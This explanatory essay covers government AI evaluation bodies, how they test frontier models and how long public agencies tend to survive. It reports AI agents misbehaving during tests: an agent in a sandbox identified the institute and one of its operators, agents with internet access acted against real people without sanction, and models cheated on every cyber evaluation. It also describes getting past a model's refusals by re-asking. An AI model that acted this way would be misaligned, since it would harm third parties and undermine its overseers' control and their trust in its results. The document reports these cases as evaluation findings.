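# Government technical expertise in AI, and whether it outlasts specific rules

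## What government AI expertise consists of

Government technical expertise in AI is a state's ability to judge AI systems with its own staff and tests, instead of relying on what developers publish. Specialised bodies for the most advanced systems are recent. The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and several other countries have their own institutes. These institutes test new models, write guidance on testing, and advise ministers on what the systems can do.

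One argument for spending on such bodies is that people who understand AI systems stay useful under new rules, even after a legislature repeals the old ones or a change in the technology makes them ineffective. Testing that argument requires knowing what would have to last, because a government can keep an institute's name and building but lose most of what made it useful. Here, technical capacity means people, test tools, access to models, and standing inside government.

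### People, tools, access and standing

The AI Security Institute, a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some study cyber attacks, while others study chemical and biological risks, persuasion, or the oversight of AI agents (models that act through software with little supervision). If the institute lost its biologists but kept its security researchers, it would still look well staffed but could tell ministers little about biological weapons.

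Their simplest tool is a task suite, a fixed set of problems that staff can give to each new model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's suite of 96 tasks for narrow cyber skills, which range from problems for a data analyst to problems for someone with at least ten years in the field. Staff also build simulated networks and workplaces. Staff at the US institute built a replica of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of files generated by language models, and used it to study how an attacker might hijack an agent working there. All this takes computing power, and the AI Security Institute lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of it in public programmes.

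Tools can spread beyond the government that paid for them. The UK institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in April 2024. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

The tools also include secure facilities. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April 2026 experiment in which staff placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Despite the staff's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute reports that in a later cyber test, for which staff had allowed internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against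 real people and organisations. The institute has since changed the security of its test environment.

Access matters most for frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The strongest models in the UK institute's cyber tests have consistently been closed, which means the developer keeps the trained parameters, or weights, private and lets others use the model only through an interface it controls. A government needs the developer's cooperation to examine such a model before release. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed memoranda with three frontier developers. These give staff access to models before and after release, and waive the developers' terms of service so that staff can try to break the safeguards,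 which ordinary customers may not do.

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an institute needs no permission to assess one. The US and UK institutes have each assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Standing is the hardest of the four to measure. It means that other parts of government ask for an institute's findings, believe them and act on them. Some of it shows in official roles. In June 2026 Jade Leung was both the UK institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The US institute chairs a taskforce on national security testing that includes the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the National Security Agency. These arrangements show that an institute is included in government discussions, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether its findings change any decisions.

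### Rules, regulators and advisory committees

A rule requires someone to do something, such as report an incident within a day. Legislators often aim rules at a chokepoint, a stage in making or supplying AI that few actors control, so that the rules reach everyone downstream. One chokepoint is the interface to a closed model, which lets the developer monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because copies run on private machines that nobody can monitor.

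In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier, though DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged further on the simulated networks. A rule written for the developer's interface does not cover a downloaded copy, but the institute's staff could download both models and measure them. Measuring a model does not stop anyone from using it, so technical capacity cannot replace a rule for that purpose.

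A regulator has legal powers to demand information and to punish. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforcement duties under the EU's AI Act. The UK institute has no such powers and depends on developers' goodwill. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it went 17 days without access in autumn 2026, after the White House had reportedly asked developers to hold new models back from UK testers. The US institute, which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn, also works by voluntary agreement. Its job, according to NIST's page on CAISSI, is to lead unclassified evaluations and help industry develop voluntary standards.

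An advisory committee is a group of outside experts who meet occasionally and comment on evidence that others have gathered. Both institutes work with one. The UK institute's advisory board includes the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. NIST staff presented the March 2026 slides to a visiting committee and ended by asking it how to speed up the recruitment of AI researchers. A committee can answer that question well, but it cannot run a hundred-million-token cyber test the following week. A government that replaced its testers with a committee would soon depend on developers for evidence.

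### An evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. For example, staff at the UK institute have run a simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", on many models and published the scores.

Staff first obtain the model, if possible before release, while the developer still has time to fix weak safeguards. Anthropic, a US developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the UK institute describes its work on that model as pre-deployment testing. The drawback of early access is that the model may still change. By May the institute had received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model), which produced stronger results.

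Next they try to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A model that fails under poor conditions may succeed under better ones, so a government that stops at the failure risks underestimating the danger. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. In cyber tests, they have also tested models with the developer's misuse filters switched off, because those filters would hide what the model can do.

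They must also decide how long the model may work, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads or writes. The AI Security Institute has capped its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens. This keeps results comparable across the years but understates what recent models can do, as the institute acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* On "The Last Ones", a model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. One such attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so even this larger allowance gives only a lower bound on its ability.

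"The Last Ones" is a test that imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with a foothold but no passwords. As The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* outlines, it has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The full attack has 32 steps. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10.

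The rise from three to six successes in ten attempts is weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview is more able, because a gap that wide would turn up by luck more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally able. Stronger evidence comes from a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version could not complete and the newer one solved in 3 of 10 attempts. Step counts also matter, because a record of only finished attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a zero without showing how close it had come.

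Governments also need staff to read what a model did during a test, which is one reason they cannot buy a test suite and do without the people. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts the test's designers did not intend. The institute has built software to help staff follow an agent's work through long transcripts, but they still have to check the interpretation against the transcript.

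A count of steps means little to a minister, so staff compare the model with human experts. The institute estimates that "The Last Ones" would take a person 20 hours. For its narrow tasks, it has timed experts on just over a third and relies on expert guesses for the rest. From these figures it derives a time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that with 2.5 million tokens per task, it would succeed four times in five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

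In February 2026 staff estimated that the frontier horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The measure then began to fail for the most capable models, because only six tasks in the suite last eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token cap, success rates were too high for staff to calculate a horizon. Test suites become obsolete as models improve, even when nobody cuts their budget, so an institute has to keep building harder ones to keep measuring frontier models.

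The last stage is reporting. Developers receive results in confidence, for example under the US memoranda, so that they can fix gaps in their safeguards before outsiders learn of them. Governments also need a judgement of what the results mean outside the test. The UK institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It did not claim more because "The Last Ones" has no human defenders and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre turns such findings into advice for businesses.

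Some reports go directly to the prime minister. The AI Security Institute's two directors sent De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the letter briefed Burnham on the growing risks, and he asked the institute to publish it. He also quoted it to a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the directors, while "highly uncertain", believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. No single test yields a conclusion that broad, so it rests on the staff's judgement, and a prime minister who repeats it in public is relying on their standing as much as on their data.

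### The main bodies and their network

Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) covers research, common testing practices, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members agreed to share results only "as appropriate", and the statement gave the network no authority over them.

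In December 2025 the members confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", but the ten members are the same, and India has not joined. By July 2026 the members had completed their first guidance on best practice, which covers elicitation, comparability between tests and keeping logs, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

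Money and staff are much harder to compare across countries. The UK institute reports £66 million a year. The government promised it a further £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The chancellor included the sum in that month's Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). In the table, a blank cell means the detail is unconfirmed, not that the body lacks a budget, staff or a legal basis.

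| Body | Parent body | Legal basis | Latest confirmed budget | Latest confirmed staff | In the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Directorate of the department; no power to compel access | £66m a year (June 2026); further £120m announced October 2026, period unconfirmed | Over 100 technical staff (October 2026) | Yes |
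| US: CAISSI | NIST, Commerce Department | Works through voluntary agreements | | | Yes |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Duties under the EU AI Act | | | Yes |
| Japan | | | | | Yes |
| South Korea | | | | | Yes |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | | | | | Yes |
| Canada: Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | | | | | Yes |
| France: National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | | | | | Yes |
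| India | | | | | No |

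## Why expertise might outlast rules

The argument that technical expertise can outlast rules has five premises:

1. A rule applies at a particular chokepoint or above a particular threshold.
2. Chokepoints weaken as AI capabilities spread to more people.
3. People who can test AI systems at one chokepoint can also test them at the next.
4. Expertise provokes less political opposition than rules do, so governments abolish it less often.
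5. Expertise takes years to build, and a government cannot improvise it in a crisis.

The argument draws on several works, though no single one makes the whole argument. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments measure AI systems continuously and keep the core of that work in-house. They expected this to give governments reusable tools and staff who could also advise on other fast-moving technologies. Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the developers that such a scheme would monitor. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why abilities that only a few developers have today will spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, concluded that society should prepare for that spread as well as try to limit it.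 The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, applied similar reasoning to the US federal government in 2026, using "AI readiness" to mean a government's ability to anticipate, prepare for and respond to advances in AI.

### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs. Pilz and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, as the first model whose training passed 10²⁵ operations, so the order's threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

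Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had created the US institute in 2023 to do work that the order gave to NIST. The institute continued under a new name, with more emphasis on national security.

The comparison is fair in one respect: Congress had not created either the reporting duty or the institute by statute, so a president could have ended both, and Trump ended only the reporting duty. But the case offers little evidence about whether advances in technology make rules obsolete. Most models were still below the threshold when Trump revoked it, and officials could have lowered it because the order required the commerce secretary to keep the technical conditions up to date.

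They would have needed to lower the threshold quite soon. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over the order's lifetime, that amounts to a factor of about 4 to 150. Even on the slow estimate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order would have needed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ when Trump revoked it, so its developer would have had nothing to report.

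### How chokepoints weaken

Pilz and colleagues put this process into a short model. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing power. Hardware turns that money into *h*(*i*) operations, and training methods turn those operations into performance, *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Because engineers keep improving both *h* and *a*, a given level of performance costs less each year, which the researchers call the access effect. A given sum of money also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

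Their figures for image recognition show how fast costs can fall. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a model that correctly labelled 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection. By 2021, it cost $5. Over roughly the same period, new methods halved the number of operations needed every nine months, and the number of operations a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Together, those rates halve the cost every six and a half months, or cut it about 160-fold in four years, close to the 200-fold fall for ImageNet.

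The access effect undermines any rule with a fixed threshold, because small companies and eventually individuals can reach the capabilities that worried legislators without crossing the threshold. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a government could lower the threshold, but it would then have to supervise a growing number of small developers, which they consider impractical and undesirable.

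The performance effect works in the other direction, because the biggest spenders benefit from the same improvements and so usually reach new abilities first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest developers deals with the most severe risks "at least for a time". A rule that covers whichever developers are ahead would therefore last longer than one with a fixed number in it, but it would miss other developers once they could afford to build the same dangerous abilities.

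Developers speed up the spread of AI capabilities when they publish a model's weights, because other people can then skip the cost of training. In the AI Security Institute's July 2026 comparison, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It therefore lagged by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

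That is modest evidence that the gap is closing. The two ranges overlap, the 2026 figure is based on two models, and the institute considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has only a few. The estimated gap also depends heavily on the choice of test. The UK institute placed DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind on narrow cyber tasks, while the US institute placed it about eight months behind on a broader set of benchmarks. When the two institutes jointly tested a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best US models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That test used 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages.

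However, the premise doesn't require the gap to be closing. If open models stayed eight or ten months behind closed ones, a rule about how developers guard their closed models would cover a given cyber ability for less than a year before people could download something similar. The downloaded model may also cost less to run. An attempt at "The Last Ones" cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a narrow task, but staff got past the refusals by asking again.

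### Testing at a different chokepoint

The US institute's work on Chinese models is the best evidence that testing skill carries over when rules change. In November 2025 the institute, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month. Staff measured its abilities in cyber attack, software engineering, science and mathematics. They found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading US models. The following April, CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4-Pro. The US government had no agreement with either developer, and the tests did not depend on any American reporting rule. Staff needed only the published weights and tests that they could also give to American models.

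The same skill is useful when a government buys AI. NIST reports that the institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate models for a federal AI platform. An agency can decline to buy a model that does badly in such a test, even if the model is legal to sell.

NIST's work on face recognition is a longer-running example. Whittlestone and Clark describe a 2018 academic audit, *Gender Shades*, which found that commercial face recognition systems performed worse for people of some genders and skin types. The audit built on a dataset and methods that NIST had developed earlier. In 2019, NIST published its own tests of more than a hundred systems.

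But all of these tests examine software, while the rules Barnett wants governments to be able to impose would apply to hardware. Inspectors would have to find large groups of AI chips, work out whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one, and detect tampering. Someone who builds simulated company networks has little of the knowledge needed for that. If governments moved their controls from models to chips, they would need different engineers, and their model testers would be useful mainly for deciding when to use the controls.

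Testing before release also depends on the developer's cooperation. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 report that the UK institute had not received frontier models before deployment, partly because developers found it difficult to deal with institutes in several countries. The problem persisted in autumn 2026, when the institute went 17 days without access. A government might therefore keep all its testers but be unable to use them when a dangerous model is about to be released.

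The best reply is that staff who lose early access can still test a model on the day of its release, and can test open-weight models whenever they like. Whittlestone and Clark designed their scheme around products that any customer could buy, and specifically ruled out privileged access to companies' internal work. Without early access, staff lose time and the chance to help a developer fix its safeguards before release. They also learn nothing about a model that a developer keeps for its own use. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, since staff keep their testing skill but get results later and for fewer models.

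### Which is easier to abolish

Expertise might attract fewer opponents than rules do. A rule imposes costs on companies, and Barnett notes that AI companies already lobby against attempts at regulation. A team of testers costs taxpayers a fairly small sum and may find flaws that a developer wants to know about.

The Trump administration's behaviour supports the premise. Six months after revoking Biden's order, it published an AI Action Plan that recommended a long list of tasks for the US institute. Its 2027 budget request proposed $27 million for the institute, according to IFP. The same administration revoked the rule but backed the testers, which is better evidence than if different governments had made those choices.

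This is still only one case, and the institute may have survived because it could not force companies to do anything, which gave them little reason to want it closed. If so, giving it powers would make it more useful but also easier to attack.

Governments can also let expertise run down without abolishing it. IFP put the US institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million, some of it a loan, and estimated that the tasks in the Action Plan would cost $84 million a year. A team can end up underfunded just because its budget fails to grow, and few people outside government will notice, whereas repealing a rule takes a public decision that opponents can contest. Counting only abolished institutes would therefore overstate how durable expertise is.

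Some rules do last. Unlike the American reporting duty, which disappeared, the European Union's AI Act is still law, although legislators have changed it since it came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

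How long a rule lasts depends largely on who made it. One president can cancel another's executive order with a signature, whereas changing an EU law requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Anyone who compares expertise only with executive orders will overestimate how much longer it lasts than rules do.

How long a rule lasts also depends on what it targets. The first two premises describe rules about making and supplying AI. Rules about using AI do not become outdated in the same way, though police still have to catch offenders. A law against fraud applies whichever model wrote the email, just as a speed limit applies whoever built the car. Bernardi and colleagues partly attribute the fall in British pedestrian deaths to speed limits.

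The strongest reply is that long-lived rules need experts to keep them workable. The European Commission proposed the postponement partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. The act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission will need expertise to decide how to change that number as the technology develops. This is a good reason to fund expertise, but it doesn't show that expertise will outlast the rules it supports.

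### Building expertise before a crisis

According to IFP, the US government improvised in spring 2026 after Anthropic and OpenAI announced Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyber attack still had no access to Mythos. These events fit the first half of Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 prediction that governments without their own measurements would be caught by surprise and then legislate in a hurry.

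But the US institute was more than two years old by then, which shows that a government can have testers and still be unprepared. IFP blames the institute's small budget, though a larger team would have solved only some of the problems IFP describes. More testers would not have given the infrastructure agency access to Mythos, and a task force needs officials with authority as well as technical advice.

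Expertise may also take less time to build than the premise suggests. The UK institute says it has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, the year it opened, so a determined government can evidently start measuring within months. A record of earlier results takes longer to build. For the July 2026 comparison, UK staff used only the 70 of their 96 narrow tasks that allowed comparison with older models. A team assembled in an emergency might write excellent tests and measure how capable the newest model was, but it would struggle to tell whether the gap between open and closed models was closing, especially if developers had withdrawn the older models.

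Tests can become outdated sooner than IFP expects. It thinks that once staff have built them, tests "can run for many years" before needing major updates, so engineers can move on to other work. But the UK institute's narrow tasks were too easy for Mythos Preview less than three years after the institute opened, so a government that let its engineers go would soon have to start again.

### Expertise with no rule to serve

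A government could do all of this well and still change nothing. Whittlestone and Clark warn of a "measurement body" that is poorly connected to the rest of government and produces findings that do not bear on any decision ministers have to make. They recommend small pilot projects for officials who already need an answer. Even good information may take a long time to have much effect. Bernardi and colleagues observe that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

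The best reply, from their own work, is that people can use technical findings to protect themselves without any rule on developers. Their example is criminals who use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. Without any control over the model, the company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise the emails, and limit how many people can open sensitive files. It can also plant false documents so that a successful thief learns less.

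Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Government testers can contribute to this cycle by identifying which attacks have become feasible and estimating how long defenders have before the ability to carry them out spreads. Testing a closed model gives defenders a few months' notice of what open-weight models will probably be able to do.

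Published findings can also influence developers directly. IBM responded to the *Gender Shades* audit by updating its face recognition system, though no law required it to. That precedent is limited because the flaw was embarrassing and IBM could fix it without giving up the product. A developer whose most profitable model is dangerous because it is so capable would have much more to lose by acting on the findings.

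Many of the measures that Bernardi and colleagues list are also rules, such as making election interference a crime and requiring human oversight of certain high-stakes decisions. Adaptation reduces a government's dependence on rules for developers, but it still requires legislators to act, and expertise alone cannot make them do so.

### Rules that governments could lose the chance to make

Governments that spend time and political attention on expertise might have less of both for making rules while rules are still possible. The analysis by Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, makes this objection serious, although he does not weigh rules against expertise. He considers an international ban on training above a set amount of computing power, with large groups of AI chips confined to data centres that inspectors can monitor. Such a ban is practical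 only while dangerous models need large clusters. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

Barnett sorts the ways of losing this option by how easily governments could reverse them. He rates advances in training methods and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult. He considers political obstacles, such as company lobbying or a refusal to accept inspections, reversible. On this view, a government that waits for better politics may lose the technical means to act before the politics improves. An institute that lasted twenty years would be of little help if effective rules became impossible in its fifth year.

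Supporters of expertise can answer that it is cheap and that good rules depend on it. IFP's estimate of $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Barnett himself wants governments to track AI capabilities and fund research into monitoring chips, both of which need technical staff. Without more expertise, legislatures would have to guess where to set a threshold, because, as Barnett accepts, nobody knows how to measure whether a system could trigger catastrophically dangerous AI development.

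This answers the objection about money better than the one about attention. Legislators have limited time for AI, and some may feel that funding an institute has dealt with the subject, though it is unclear whether this happens. A government can reduce the risk by passing simple rules early and using its experts to improve them later. For example, it could require companies to report what their models can do and how many chips they hold. Barnett recommends reporting requirements of this kind.

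The remaining disagreement is about how much warning governments will get. Barnett advises them to act before they have clear evidence, because a point of no return may be visible only after it has passed. Relying on expertise first makes sense if testers will spot danger in time to legislate. Events in April 2026 partly support each side. The UK institute recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began, and it examined Mythos Preview early enough to warn defenders. But its staff could not tell how far the model's abilities went.

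## What survival means, and how earlier technical agencies fared

Because technical capacity can drain away without any public decision, anyone who claims that it outlasts rules needs a way to tell how much of it is left. Durability means how much of a body's capacity survives a change of government, policy or technology, and eight tests can measure it:

1. **Legal existence:** the law, order or decision that created the body is still in force.
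2. **Mandate:** the body still has the task of judging the technology it was set up to judge.
3. **Money:** its budget covers the work that the mandate requires.
4. **Staff:** it employs people who can do the technical work, whether or not they are the original ones.
5. **Leadership:** its head can report an unwelcome finding and keep the job.
6. **Access:** staff can examine what they have to judge, such as an AI model or a crashed aircraft.
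7. **Freedom to publish:** the body can release its findings without permission from the people they embarrass.
8. **Use:** decision-makers ask for the findings and act on them, or at least explain why they have not.

Test tools have no entry of their own, because they soon go out of date without staff and money to renew them.

### Two imaginary institutes

Suppose an AI institute keeps its name, legal basis and budget, but every expert leaves. It still meets the tests of legal existence, mandate and money, and its director's job is safe. Developers may keep offering it models under the old agreements, though none of the remaining staff could test them. The institute is free to publish but has nothing new to report. Government use of its findings may last longest, because ministers who trusted last year's findings could easily trust this year's, even if the remaining staff had copied them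 from a developer's press release. While that trust lasts, the empty institute could do more harm than having no institute.

Suppose that a government abolishes the institute but moves its whole team, with its test suites, to an intelligence agency. The institute no longer exists legally, but all its experts are still at work. Their access is uncertain, because developers made their agreements with the institute and might not want to renew them with an intelligence agency. The team would probably publish less. It might have more influence on ministers, or it might be overlooked in a large organisation with other priorities.

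Adding up the passes could rank the empty institute above the transferred team, although only the team could test a model the following week. Staff and access matter most at any given moment, while money, mandate and legal existence matter over a longer period because they allow a body to replace what it has lost. A score is therefore meaningful only for a stated date, since the empty institute could start hiring again and a team without a budget would eventually break up.

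### How long agencies live

Political scientists have counted how many government agencies survive, and their answers differ widely. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, found that 148 of the 175 agencies within US government departments in 1923, or 85%, were still there in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of the 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, though Lewis's article gives 62%.

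Two later studies found results closer to Lewis's. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) corrected Lewis's earlier data and removed agencies that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary. Of the 398 agencies left, 227 had ended. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed 63 bodies that the US government set up between 1933 and 1936, during Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Only 16 still existed in 2007.

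These percentages are hard to compare because Kaufman followed every agency for up to 50 years, while many of Lewis's agencies were only a few years old when his study stopped. A fairer measure divides the number of endings by the number of agency-years (one agency existing for one year).

| Study | Agencies | Ended | Endings per 100 agency-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923, followed to 1973 | 27 (15%) | 0.3 to 0.4 |
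| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–1936, followed to 2007 | 47 (75%) | 2.5 |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–1997, followed to 1997 | 251 (59%) | 3.8 |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 from the same period, without temporary agencies | 227 (57%) | 3.6 |

On this measure, Lewis's agencies ended about ten times as often as Kaufman's, partly because the two researchers defined "ended" differently. Kaufman counted an agency as surviving for as long as it had "uninterruptedly maintained organizational boundaries". Lewis started from an official list of agencies that the government had closed, moved or renamed. The United States Government Manual's *History of Agency Organizational Changes* (2020) is a later edition of that list. Lewis removed agencies that had only changed their name or moved intact to a larger agency. He still counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had all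 changed, even if its staff continued some of the same work.

Two agencies that closed in the mid-1990s both ended by Lewis's definition, but their staff fared differently. After Republicans won control of Congress, they eliminated the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs within three months. They also ended the National Biological Service, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey.

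The measured death rate of organisations depends on how death is defined. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, cites a study that followed US trade associations over 83 years and found that 10.6% had disbanded. The figure would have been 32.7%, about three times as high, if the study had also counted associations that merged, changed into something else or vanished from the records.

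If definitions had a similar effect on government agencies, a roughly fourfold gap would remain between Kaufman's and Lewis's figures. Kaufman's choice of agencies probably explains much of that gap. He looked only at 1923 and 1973, so he missed every agency created and closed in between. Many of the agencies he studied had already survived for decades, and he looked only inside departments, where agencies may be safer. According to Boin and colleagues, Kaufman readily admitted that his selection favoured continuity.

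Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, compared twelve studies from several countries and found that some researchers count a change of name as an ending, because they see it as an act of political control that should be recorded. By that standard, the UK and US AI institutes both ended in 2025, and the US institute ended again in 2026, though neither has ended by Kaufman's standard.

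### When agencies are most at risk

Carpenter and Lewis proposed that an agency's risk of being closed should start low, rise, and then fall. An older theory held that the risk falls steadily with age, as agencies gain allies and clients. In Carpenter and Lewis's account, politicians know little about a new agency's performance and learn mainly from rare events such as a scandal or a visible failure. Closing an agency is difficult and almost impossible to undo, so politicians wait until the bad news is serious enough to justify closing it. The risk should therefore rise as evidence comes in, and later fall because the agencies that remain are mostly those that seldom fail.

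Carpenter and Lewis's data broadly fit this explanation. An agency's yearly risk of ending peaked when it was about five years old, and half of all agencies lasted no more than about 12 years. There was a second, smaller peak at 28 years, but few agencies were old enough to contribute to it. Another possible explanation is that an agency's founders tend to lose power after a few years. Carpenter and Lewis allowed for changes of party control and still found that the risk rose and then fell. Neither AI institute will be five years old until 2028.

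Party politics also had a large effect. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of being closed was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. The risk was greatest when one party had controlled both Congress and the White House at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. These agencies were about 20% less likely to survive ten years. But parties also close agencies they created themselves. Democrats created the New Deal bodies, and 83% of those that ended did so under a Democratic president and Congress.

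This evidence gives only a rough forecast for an AI institute. Lewis left out advisory bodies and research institutions, and a testing institute has something in common with both. In the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed, advisory bodies tended to be shorter-lived and regulators longer-lived, which is discouraging for an institute that cannot regulate. The studies also mostly measure legal existence and, to some extent, mandate, so the other tests of survival need histories of individual agencies. Carpenter and Lewis, for example, chose not to count agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective, partly because they considered such cases rare.

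### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Members of Congress had been voting on matters such as supersonic airliners and missile defence, and they relied for technical advice on the president's agencies and on companies with a commercial interest. The office opened in 1974 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. By the mid-1990s, it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year.

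A study usually began with a request from a congressional committee. Staff then gathered a panel of outside experts and interested groups, reviewed the evidence and wrote a report that set out several options without recommending one. Staff produced about 750 reports and papers in all. One, from 1983, found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees. Five years later, Congress barred most private employers from doing so.

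The office also published findings that annoyed powerful people. In 1984 it released a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, on President Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to serve as a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office's managers had other experts review it and kept it in print.

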